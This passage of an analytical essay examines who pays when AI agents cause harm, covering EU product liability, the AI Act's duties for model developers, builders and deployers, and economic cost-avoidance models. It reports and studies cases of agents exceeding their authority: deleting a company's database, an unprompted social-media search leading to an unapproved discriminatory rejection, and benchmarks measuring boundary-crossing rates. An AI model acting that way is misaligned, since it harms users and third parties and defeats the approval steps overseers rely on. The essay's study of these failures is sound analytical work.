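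PocketOS's claim under the directive would fail because PocketOS is a company and because its database was used for business. The business use would also have defeated a claim by Crane, even if he had owned the business in his own name, and claims by the owners of the rental firms. The travelers who arrived to find no record of their booking are natural persons, but they lost time and perhaps money. The directive does not compensate purely financial loss, so apparently nobody affected by the PocketOS deletion could have used it to claim against any maker. The manufacturer that lost $2 million when an agent canceled its freight would be in the same position.

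Mistaken payments fall outside the directive for the same reason. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and notes that the directive makes a company selling an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive also excludes leaked data, so the people whose details Alice's agent exposed in the Singapore hypothetical would have to turn to data protection law.

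Data also gets less protection than other property. If an agent wrecks a laptop that a freelance translator uses for both work and family photographs, the translator can claim for the laptop. But the recitals exclude data used even partly for work, because lawmakers feared too many lawsuits.

### A consumer's deleted photographs

Suppose Marta, a translator in Germany, buys a desktop agent that went on sale in 2027. Its builder used another company's model. She asks it to clear some space on her computer, and it permanently deletes 20 years of family photographs along with some of her translations. She has no backup. A recovery firm restores everything for €4,000, of which €1,000 is for the translations.

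Marta can claim €3,000, because the directive covers the cost of restoring private data but not data she uses for work. If she had kept a free backup, she would have had little or no material loss. If the photographs were permanently lost, she might receive less, because she would have no recovery bill and family photographs have almost no market value. Compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law, and German law generally gives none for lost belongings.

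She sues both companies. If the court finds that the agent should have asked before deleting anything permanently, and that the model was defective because it too readily treated unfamiliar files as junk, both companies are liable and she can collect the full €3,000 from either. The builder cannot use her user agreement to limit or exclude its liability under the directive, and the developer cannot use its contract with the builder against her. A court may reduce or refuse her compensation if her own carelessness contributed to the loss, for example if she approved the deletion without reading the list of files.

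The company that pays can then seek recourse, or contribution, from the other under national law. If the court sets the builder's share at 60% and the developer's at 40%, the builder should end up paying €1,800 and the developer €1,200, though contracts can change that result.

| Situation | Builder bears | Developer bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either company pays Marta, then recovers the other's share | €1,800 | €1,200 |
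| The builder had promised to indemnify the developer | €3,000 | €0 |
| The developer is small, the builder waived recourse, and the builder pays Marta | €3,000 | €0 |
| The same waiver applies, but the developer pays Marta | €1,800 | €1,200 |
| The builder is insolvent, so the developer pays Marta | €0 | €3,000 |

The waiver in the third and fourth rows comes from Article 12. A manufacturer that builds software into its product can agree not to seek recourse from the software's maker, if that maker was a small or micro enterprise when it put the software on the market. Under EU definitions, that means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked and partner companies. Lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation by small software firms, and reasoned that the maker of the whole product was liable anyway. The waiver only stops the builder from claiming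 against the developer. If Marta collects from the developer, the developer can recover the builder's €1,800 share but still bears its own €1,200.

This exception protects the wrong party in a typical agent supply chain, where a small builder buys from a very large model developer. The directive has no rule on waivers in favor of large suppliers. It prohibits contractual limits only on liability to the injured person, so the liability caps and indemnities in developers' standard terms can still determine who bears the loss, unless they are unenforceable under national law.

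A cap like the freight builder's $60,000 would not matter for Marta's €3,000 loss. But if a faulty update caused the same loss to 10,000 people, the developer's 40% share would be €12 million, far above the cap.

### Transposition by the member states

A directive sets the result that member states' laws must achieve, and each state must then *transpose* it, or write it into national law. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's count from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

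Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will almost certainly be late. Five days before the deadline, its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on November 12 (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The delays matter because a person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. If Marta lived in a state that missed the deadline, the court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. That might help her argue that software is a product, but it is unlikely to give her a new right to compensation for deleted files. She might instead have a claim against the state for failing to transpose the directive in time.

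States generally may not give claimants more or less protection than the directive does, but some differences will remain. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the development-risk defense, as the directive permits, while Germany keeps it for most products. Denmark plans to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors, and Reed Smith expects disputes over whether the directive allows this.

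### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

Businesses such as PocketOS have to rely on contract or on a claim based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system to do something harmful. It would not have created strict liability or told states what counts as fault.

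If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to show that this link was reasonably likely and that the output caused the damage, and the defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For AI systems not classed as high-risk, which would include most coding agents, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

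Both companies and consumers could have used these rules, for any type of damage that national law compensates. If PocketOS had been a European company and had proved that a builder carelessly omitted an approval step, it might not have had to prove exactly how the omission led to the deletion. It would still have needed a national law that compensates its loss.

Both questions now depend on national law, which varies. German tort law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, and usually does not compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness. French law has no such general bar. A rental business that lost a weekend's bookings might therefore have a claim in France but not in Germany, even if the same agent made the same mistake.

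Some lawmakers want to bring the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development too. That would address a gap in the Product Liability Directive, which exempts a manufacturer that proves it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer whose agent broke into someone's computer during an internal test would probably try that defense.

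### The objection that the richest company pays

The usual objection to joint liability is that claimants will pursue whichever company has the most money, however small its part in the harm. In an agent supply chain, that company is often the model developer.

Suppose an agent controlling a warehouse machine injures a visitor, who proves a loss of €500,000. The court assigns 90% of the responsibility to the builder and 10% to the developer. The builder is bankrupt, so the developer has to pay all €500,000, and its right to recover €450,000 from the builder is worth little.

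Under the directive, though, the developer owes nothing, however rich it is, unless its model was defective and helped cause the injury. If the builder were solvent, the developer could recover the €450,000 from it. The objection therefore applies mainly when another liable company cannot pay and someone else has to bear its share of the loss. If each company owed only its own share, the visitor would receive €50,000 and bear the other €450,000. The developer at least chose to supply the builder and could have required it to carry insurance, while the visitor could do nothing to prepare for the builder's bankruptcy.

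The objection has more force when someone other than a maker contributed. Article 13 does not let a maker owe the injured person less because a third party helped cause the damage. If an attacker plants a prompt injection and a defective agent obeys it, the makers pay for the attacker's part and will seldom find anyone to recover it from. They also pay for a careless deployer's part, though national law may let them recover some of it. The rule is hard on a developer whose model had only a minor defect, but without it, makers could reduce their liability by blaming the attacker in cases where a safer agent would have resisted the attack.

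A legislature could soften joint liability without abandoning it. Many US states make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. That rule would protect the developer in the warehouse case, at the visitor's expense. A legislature could take a less harsh approach and require builders of agents that can physically injure people to carry insurance, so that the developer pays a bankrupt builder's share only when the insurance runs out. The directive does neither, but it allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot collect from any liable company.

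## The view that regulation should fix each company's duties in advance

On the regulatory view, the law should specify what precautions each company must take before an agent starts work, and a public authority should enforce those duties whether or not anyone sues. Joint liability helps an injured person only if she discovers the harm and decides to sue, and many people never do. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring agent usually can't tell from the rejection email whether a recruiter read her application, and her loss may be too uncertain to justify a lawsuit.

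Duties fixed by law also limit how much responsibility the strongest company can shift to its customers by contract. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that American software companies have sometimes left users to manage risks that the users could not control. A legal duty to keep logs also provides more evidence if a dispute reaches court. But companies whose agents would never have hurt anyone also bear the cost of complying, and lawmakers have to predict which uses will be dangerous.

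The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the leading example of this approach. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, and it reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

### The dates now in force

A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk under Annex I. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late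 technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 (fines possible from August 2, 2026) |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

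Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one copy before then also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A builder could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules, though agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long, because builders often replace the AI model behind an agent, and a regulator could well consider that a significant change.

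### One hiring agent and three companies

Suppose a recruitment-software company builds a hiring agent on another company's model and sells it to a logistics firm in Belgium. The agent is allowed to read applications, rank them and draft replies, but a recruiter has to approve every rejection. The agent also looks up the applicants on social media without being asked. It finds that one of them, Sofia, is pregnant, moves her down the list and sends her a rejection without waiting for approval. The agent first went on sale in 2028, so all the duties apply.

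Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but an agent that ranks applicants doesn't qualify because it profiles people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines the *provider* as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the software company is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer. If the logistics firm had built the agent for itself, it would have been both.

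| Company | Before use | During use | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Document training and testing; explain the model's abilities and limits to builders | Keep that information current | Report serious incidents, if the model poses systemic risk |
| Software company (AI Act provider) | Manage risks; build in logging and human oversight; write instructions; assess and register the agent | Monitor how the agent performs; keep the logs it controls | Correct the fault; report serious incidents |
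| Logistics firm (deployer) | Appoint competent people to oversee the agent | Follow the instructions; monitor; keep logs; tell applicants | Inform the provider and the authorities; suspend use if the agent presents a risk |

**The model developer** has duties even if it does not know that anyone will use its model for hiring. It must document how it trained and tested the model, and show regulators this documentation on request. It must also give companies that build on the model a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do. If its tests showed that the model often uses tools nobody asked it to use, the software company needs to know.

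Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty will produce much useful information. A developer can report good results across many tasks and add a few general cautions, and the Act gives the builder few ways to demand more. The logistics firm doesn't receive this information, so it learns of the model's weaknesses only if the builder passes them on. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

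*Systemic risk* means the potential of the most capable models to cause serious harm across the EU. Developers of such models must also test them adversarially, reduce those risks and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Loss of control comes closest to Sofia's case, but one wrongful rejection is far smaller than the large-scale harm these duties address. Gardhouse and colleagues also write that following the Code creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Omnibus's recitals contradict this. Following the Code can help a developer show that it complied, but a regulator does not have to presume compliance.

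**The software company** has the most duties. Article 9 requires it to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the agent's lifecycle, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that a hiring agent with web access might search for details of an applicant's private life. The agent must also log events automatically, but the Act prescribes detailed contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems. It is unclear whether a log that recorded the rejection email but not the social-media search would break the rules, though it would be nearly useless to Sofia.

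Under Article 14, the people overseeing the agent must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. An approval step for rejections serves this purpose well if the software enforces it. An instruction in the system prompt is not enough, because the model may not follow it. Nannini and colleagues argue that the controls on an agent's permissions should be outside the model. For the hiring agent, the mail system would block each rejection until a recruiter clicked a button to approve it.

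Before selling the agent, the software company must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the agent meets these requirements. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the rest of the list, which includes a signed declaration, a CE mark and registration. For hiring systems, the company does the assessment itself, without an outside inspector, so the quality of the check depends largely on the company's honesty and skill.

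**The logistics firm** must follow the instructions for use that come with the agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the agent on them. If it finds a serious incident, which can include a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, it must inform the software company immediately, and then the authorities.

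Gardhouse and colleagues think that the Act requires too little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions and may have more control over it than anyone else. They count only monitoring and logging as deployer duties that affect performance. This seems to understate the duty to follow the instructions supplied with the agent. If the software company's instructions tell customers not to connect the agent to the open web, a logistics firm that does so breaks the law as well as its contract. The instructions can therefore make the agent's scope legally binding.

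A builder could abuse this by telling customers to check everything the agent does. But the Act also requires the builder to design an agent that people can effectively oversee, and no recruiter can check hundreds of rankings properly in an afternoon. A regulator could therefore treat that instruction as a sign of poor design.

Who broke the rules in Sofia's case would depend on why the email went out. The most likely offender is the software company if the approval step was only a line in the prompt, or the logistics firm if it switched off a working approval step against the instructions. The developer probably complied if it warned builders about the model's tendency, even though that tendency started the sequence.

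### How another company becomes the provider

These roles can change after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the amended text, lists three ways in which a deployer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
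- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A staffing agency that sold the hiring agent under its own brand would become the provider by the first route. A contract can allocate the provider's duties differently in that case, but the Act does not allow this for the other two routes. The third route applies to an employer that buys an agent made for answering customers and uses it to rank applicants.

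The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the company that replaces it. The Omnibus made this duty more specific, requiring the original provider to supply enough technical documentation for an assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. An employer that has repurposed a customer-service agent needs this help because it must now carry out a conformity assessment for software it did not write. The duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

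Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts, which made clear that model developers must sign one. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is free.

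This is a real but modest change from standard terms that promise cover only for intellectual property claims. The agreement must address information and help, but the Act does not regulate liability caps or indemnities between the companies. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish model terms, but companies don't have to use them. The Omnibus also made both sides of the agreement subject to fines if they fail to comply with these rules. A small builder whose model developer refuses to sign may therefore be in breach itself, and its only safe option would be to use another model.

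### What a ban on high-risk use achieves

A developer may be able to avoid most of these duties by forbidding high-risk use in its usage policy. Whether this works depends on what else it tells customers and on whether it supplies a whole system or only a model.

A developer might supply a complete, general-purpose office assistant that an employer then starts using to rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk from the start unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising or examples promote such uses. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, which it thinks may be hard to rebut. The guidelines are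 still a draft and will not bind courts even when final.

Read together, the draft and Article 25 would have roughly these results:

| What the original provider tells customers | Provider of the hiring system | Must the original provider help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant suits any office task | Original provider | It owes all the provider's duties itself |
| The terms ban hiring use, but the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs | Original provider | It owes all the provider's duties itself |
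| The agent is only for answering customers, with no mention of high-risk uses | Employer | Yes |
| All the materials clearly rule out hiring and other high-risk uses | Employer | No |

A clear and consistent ban therefore makes the employer the provider and frees the original provider from helping. A careful developer of a general assistant has good reason to adopt one, since it would otherwise owe the full set of high-risk duties for a product it did not design for hiring. An employer that ignores the ban is then legally responsible for an assessment it has almost no means of carrying out. This is defensible as a punishment for ignoring a clear warning, but it does not help the applicants.

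The cooperation duty looks much weaker than the Omnibus's detailed wording suggests. It mainly helps customers of companies that sold an agent for a narrow, harmless purpose and never thought to rule out dangerous uses. Such a company can escape the duty for future sales by adding a sentence to its documentation that clearly rules out those uses.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies may not qualify as bans on hiring use, because they allow it subject to human-review rules. A general assistant sold on those terms would probably count as high-risk under the Commission's draft.

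The exception covers an "AI system", so it does not apply to a developer that supplies only a model without an interface. Even if that developer bans hiring use, it must still document the model for the companies that build on it, and the rule on written agreements has no exception for suppliers that forbade the use. But a developer could hardly be expected to sign an agreement about a hiring agent that its customer had concealed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this point.

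A ban also keeps its ordinary effect as a contract term, including any indemnity that the customer owes for breaking it.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

Under the Act, the duties that apply depend on what the provider intended the system for, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a weak basis for regulating agents, because it is hard to say in advance what a general and adaptable agent will do. They welcome the Commission's draft, which gives more weight to how a provider presents the product than to its disclaimer.

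The draft does not solve the problem of an agent that changes its own job. Suppose a manager tells an office assistant to handle her inbox while she is away, and it finds 200 job applications, ranks them and rejects half. If the developer had clearly excluded hiring everywhere, the assistant was not high-risk when it was sold. The manager never decided to use it for hiring, so it is doubtful that her employer changed its intended purpose. There may then be no provider of a high-risk system, and none of the duties designed to protect applicants would apply. Foreseeable misuse does not fill this gap well, because the Act ties it to human behavior and interaction with other systems, and it matters mainly once a system is high-risk.

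Many agents also do serious damage without being classed as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place an ordinary coding agent under the Act's transparency rules and perhaps the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. The Act's high-risk chapter would not have required Cursor to ask before deleting PocketOS's database. A furniture shop's agent mainly has to make clear that it is an AI, even if it gives bad advice about burns.

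Even for high-risk agents, the required qualities are hard to measure. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and consistency. Gardhouse and colleagues apply these requirements to an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. No single output was inaccurate in the way a misread X-ray is. Robustness fits better because it concerns how a system copes with changing conditions, but the Act mostly discusses backups and fail-safes for technical faults.

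Article 9's continuous risk management is more promising, since it lets the builder learn from failures that appear only in use. But it covers only risks that the builder can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that this leaves out harm that emerges from an agent's interactions with people and other systems. That may be too pessimistic for the failures that matter most here, because the builder can by design withhold the power to send emails or delete volumes, even though it can't predict every odd thing an agent will try.

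Nannini and colleagues are stricter about *behavioral drift*, in which an agent's conduct changes after release, for example as it stores memories or adapts to feedback. The builder may then be selling an agent that behaves differently from the one it assessed. Large enough changes could count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its builder cannot trace these changes. Taken literally, this would keep some hiring agents off the EU market from December 2027. The conclusion applies only to untraceable drift, though, and a builder could probably avoid that by limiting the agent's memory, fixing the model version and logging every tool call.

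One recommendation is for builders to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory would also give developers and deployers a written statement of the agent's scope to use in their contracts.

Official guidance has been slow to appear. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish the main technical standards by the end of the year. Supervision is also split when different companies make the model and the agent. In Sofia's case, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent. If one company makes both, the AI Office generally supervises both, but that is also the case with the least to dispute. With separate makers, a dispute over whether the model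 or the agent caused a failure would involve both regulators.

### Fines, and what a breach means in court

The companies in Sofia's case face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms. If the software company is medium-sized, with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

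None of that money goes to Sofia. The Act lets her complain to an authority and ask the logistics firm to explain the agent's part in its decision, but it has no rule on who owes her compensation or how the companies should share it, so she needs other law for that. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is sex discrimination, and that the employer is liable even if it was not at fault. Sofia can therefore sue the logistics firm without proving any breach of the AI Act. The Act is mainly of practical use to her, because she learns from the notice that an agent was involved and may learn from the logs what it did.

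A breach of the AI Act matters more where a claimant has to prove carelessness, because a court may treat the Act's requirements as a measure of what a reasonable company would have done. German law goes further and allows damages for a negligent breach of a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, but German courts have yet to settle which of the Act's duties qualify. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaching a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, but the directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity.

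In any of these claims, the breach must normally be connected to the harm. If the software company forgot to register the agent, it broke the law, but that did not cause Sofia's rejection. A missing approval step caused it, and the logistics firm could cite that when asking the software company to reimburse what it paid her. The software company could likewise seek reimbursement from the model developer if the developer had concealed a known failure mode that their written agreement required it to disclose. The liability caps in both contracts could still limit how much either company recovers.

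Full compliance does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability either. The Act sets minimum requirements for whole categories of systems, and a judge could still find that a careful company would have done more for a particular agent, especially if the company already knew of the risk from an earlier failure.

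## Which company could have prevented the failure at least cost

The AI Act sets minimum precautions but leaves open which company should do more when the minimum is not enough. The usual economic answer is that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The views described so far differ largely on who that is. Supporters of the deployer-first view point to permissions and supervision, while supporters of the manufacturer view point to training.

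### Calabresi and Shavell

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, since preventing every accident would cost more than it saved. He proposed placing losses on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can reduce this total most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to skip the rest. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this into a test for courts. The judge decides only which party was better placed to weigh these costs and act accordingly, not whether a particular precaution was worth taking. A deployer that could have stopped an agent but knew little about how it behaves might not be the better-placed party.

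In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell modeled accidents that two parties can each help prevent. The expected loss, *L(x, y)*, depends on how much one party spends on precautions, *x*, and how much the other spends, *y*. The aim is to minimize *x + y + L(x, y)*, so the right precaution for one party depends on what the other does.

Shavell's two parties were an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a pedestrian. If the driver always pays in full, the pedestrian has no financial reason to be careful. A negligence rule can make both careful if courts set the standard of care correctly. The same reasoning applies to two companies whose combined product injures an outsider, except that neither company suffers the harm itself, so the law has to give both of them a reason to prevent it.

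### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $2 million loss, so the expected loss is $20,000 per deployment. The builder can tighten the agent's permissions for $5,000, which alone cuts the expected loss to $5,000. The developer can train the model better for $20 per deployment, which alone cuts it to $10,000. Doing both cuts the expected loss to $2,000.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
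| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Builder tightens permissions | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer improves training | $20 | $10,000 | $10,020 |
| Both | $5,020 | $2,000 | $7,020 |

If only one company could act, the total cost would be $20 lower if the builder did. But a rule that makes only the builder pay gives the developer no financial reason to improve its training, and the total cost stays at $10,000. If only the developer pays, the total cost is $10,020. Either rule wastes about $3,000 per deployment.

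Making both companies pay doesn't necessarily fix this. If they split every loss equally, the developer improves its training, since $20 is trivial compared with what it saves. The builder's permissions would then cut the expected loss by another $8,000, but the builder would not spend $5,000 on them because it would keep only $4,000 of that saving. An equal split therefore costs as much as exempting the builder altogether.

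In this example, both companies act only if the builder bears more than 62.5% of the loss, while a share of 1% is enough for the developer. A developer share above 37.5% would therefore lead the builder to skip its precaution. This is a little surprising, because people often argue that a company able to prevent harm cheaply should bear most of the liability. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with companies that host or deploy models sharing it when their choices contribute. There may be good reasons for that, such as the laboratories' ability to pay, but a low cost of prevention is a weak one.

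A negligence rule avoids the problem of choosing shares. If courts require both precautions and make a company that skips its own pay the whole loss, complying costs the builder $5,000 instead of $10,000 and the developer $20 instead of $5,000, so both comply. The remaining $2,000 loss falls on injured people unless the law imposes liability without fault. Courts must also decide what good training would have looked like, which is much harder than deciding whether an agent had permission to delete a database.

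### What the example assumes

The $20 figure matters most. It might be a $2 million training effort spread over 100,000 deployments. Over only 500 deployments, the same effort would cost $4,000 each, more than the $3,000 it saves once the permissions are tight, so it would be better for the builder to act alone. The argument for exposing the developer to liability is therefore strongest for widely used models and for failures that recur across many jobs.

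The two precautions also have to prevent partly different failures. If tight permissions already blocked every failure that better training would prevent, the training would save nothing. The builder's $5,000 should include the value of the useful work that tighter permissions stop the agent from doing, which for some products would be far more than the cost of changing the settings.

Both companies also have to be able to pay for the losses they are liable for. Suppose the builder has only $500,000, and spending $5,000 on tighter permissions would reduce the chance of the $2 million loss from 1% to 0.25%. If the builder alone is liable, tighter permissions reduce its expected payment from $5,000 to $1,250. That saves it $3,750, which is less than the permissions cost, so it does nothing. The developer does nothing either because it isn't liable, and the total expected cost returns to $20,000.

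Finally, the example assumes that the companies can't solve the problem by contract. If they could bargain easily, a solvent builder that bore the whole loss would pay the developer $20 to save itself $3,000. In practice, a small builder cannot order its own version of a commercial model at that price, and would struggle to check whether the training had worked. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a similar problem, in which a user, an agent provider and an online platform make investments that they cannot fully specify in a contract beforehand. In the model, if users have an unconditional right to send agents to the platform, the agent provider invests too little in safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people.

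### Experiments on changing one part of an agent

Real companies rarely know figures as exact as these, but several experiments in 2026 measured how often agents overstep under different conditions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks and ran each with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Every task had a permitted way to finish, but the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action possible too. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. These results and the earlier tests by Qu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the precautions available to each company.

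| What changes | Who mainly controls it | How often agents overstepped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, in the same software | Model developer | 10.5% to 26.6% in OpenAI's software (Zhang and colleagues); 11.8% to 27.7% in Claude Code (Qu and colleagues) |
| Reasoning effort | Developer or builder | 19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Written limits in the request | Builder or user | 0% to 3.9% with them, 15.8% to 21.1% without, on 76 paired tasks (Qu and colleagues) |
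| The agent software, with the same model | Builder | 1.1% to 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Qu and colleagues); 13.5% to 18.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Whether the agent consulted the user first | Builder and user | 14.0% if it did, 21.6% if it did not (Zhang and colleagues) |

Changing the model helps, even between models that are about equally useful. GPT-5.6 Sol had the 10.5% rate and GLM 5.3 had the 26.6% rate, and each completed about 95% of its tasks. However, these were the lowest and highest rates among 24 combinations of model, software and effort setting. Averaged over all the software and effort settings, the four models ranged only from 15.4% to 23.7%.

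*ScopeBench* (2026) found a wider spread when it ran eight models through security-testing jobs in one framework. When the only route to the goal crossed a stated boundary, the models crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, and models of very similar ability differed significantly. This suggests that a developer can make a model more restrained without making it less capable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that overstepping rose with capability and reached 43% to 61% among the most capable models. Agents had finished 86% of the tasks analyzed within bounds at least once, so most of the tasks did not require overstepping. If overstepping continues to rise with capability, developers will have to pay for better restraint again with each new generation of models.

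Apparently, neither more reasoning nor resistance to attackers is a substitute for better training. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious text. The rate may be lower with planted text because developers have trained their models specifically against it. If so, similar training might also reduce overstepping under ordinary pressures.

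Written limits cost almost nothing, but their effect is inconsistent. Qu and colleagues found a 17.1-point difference with GLM-4.6 on the paired tasks, but only 2.6 points in the full set, where they also varied other features of the tasks. When they regenerated the paired tasks, one model's rate without written limits was 6.6% in one version and 21.1% in another. A builder should write the limits down, but cannot predict from these results how much harm that would prevent.

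**Changing the agent software** had a very large effect in one experiment and a small one in the other. OpenHands was by far the most cautious product in the tests by Qu and colleagues, but it did about as badly as the others in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. This is probably because the second team gave all three kinds of software equivalent business tools and let none of them block the forbidden action. If so, the protection comes from blocking or pausing certain actions, which a builder could make any product do. This is an inference, because the products also differ in other ways.

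Caution did not obviously make the agents less useful. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the three more permissive products. But the OpenHands figure excludes runs that timed out, which may inflate it, and none of these figures includes the time a person would spend answering questions.

Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to consult, so the agents that asked may have been more careful or had clearer tasks. The simulated user also refused every out-of-scope proposal, while a real user who receives many requests might approve some without reading them. Agents still overstepped in 14% of the runs in which they asked, so an approval step that the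 software enforces is probably safer than relying on the agent to ask.

Tighter limits also block some actions that users would have welcomed. *OverAct* (2026), a set of 720 test episodes, counts every tool an agent uses beyond the minimum that the user's literal words require, but it does not assume that the user would object to every extra step. A builder that enforced that minimum would make its agent safer but less convenient for customers.

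These results make the worked example's reductions look reasonable. In the example, better training halved the expected loss; in both experiments, the best model in a given product overstepped roughly 60% less often than the worst. Tighter permissions cut the example's expected loss by three-quarters, while moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Code to OpenHands cut overstepping by 96%. But switching models is not the same as retraining one, and less frequent overstepping may not reduce losses proportionally. The experiments also did not measure what any precaution cost the company taking it. The evidence for exposing both companies to liability is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular split.

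### Agents with almost no restrictions

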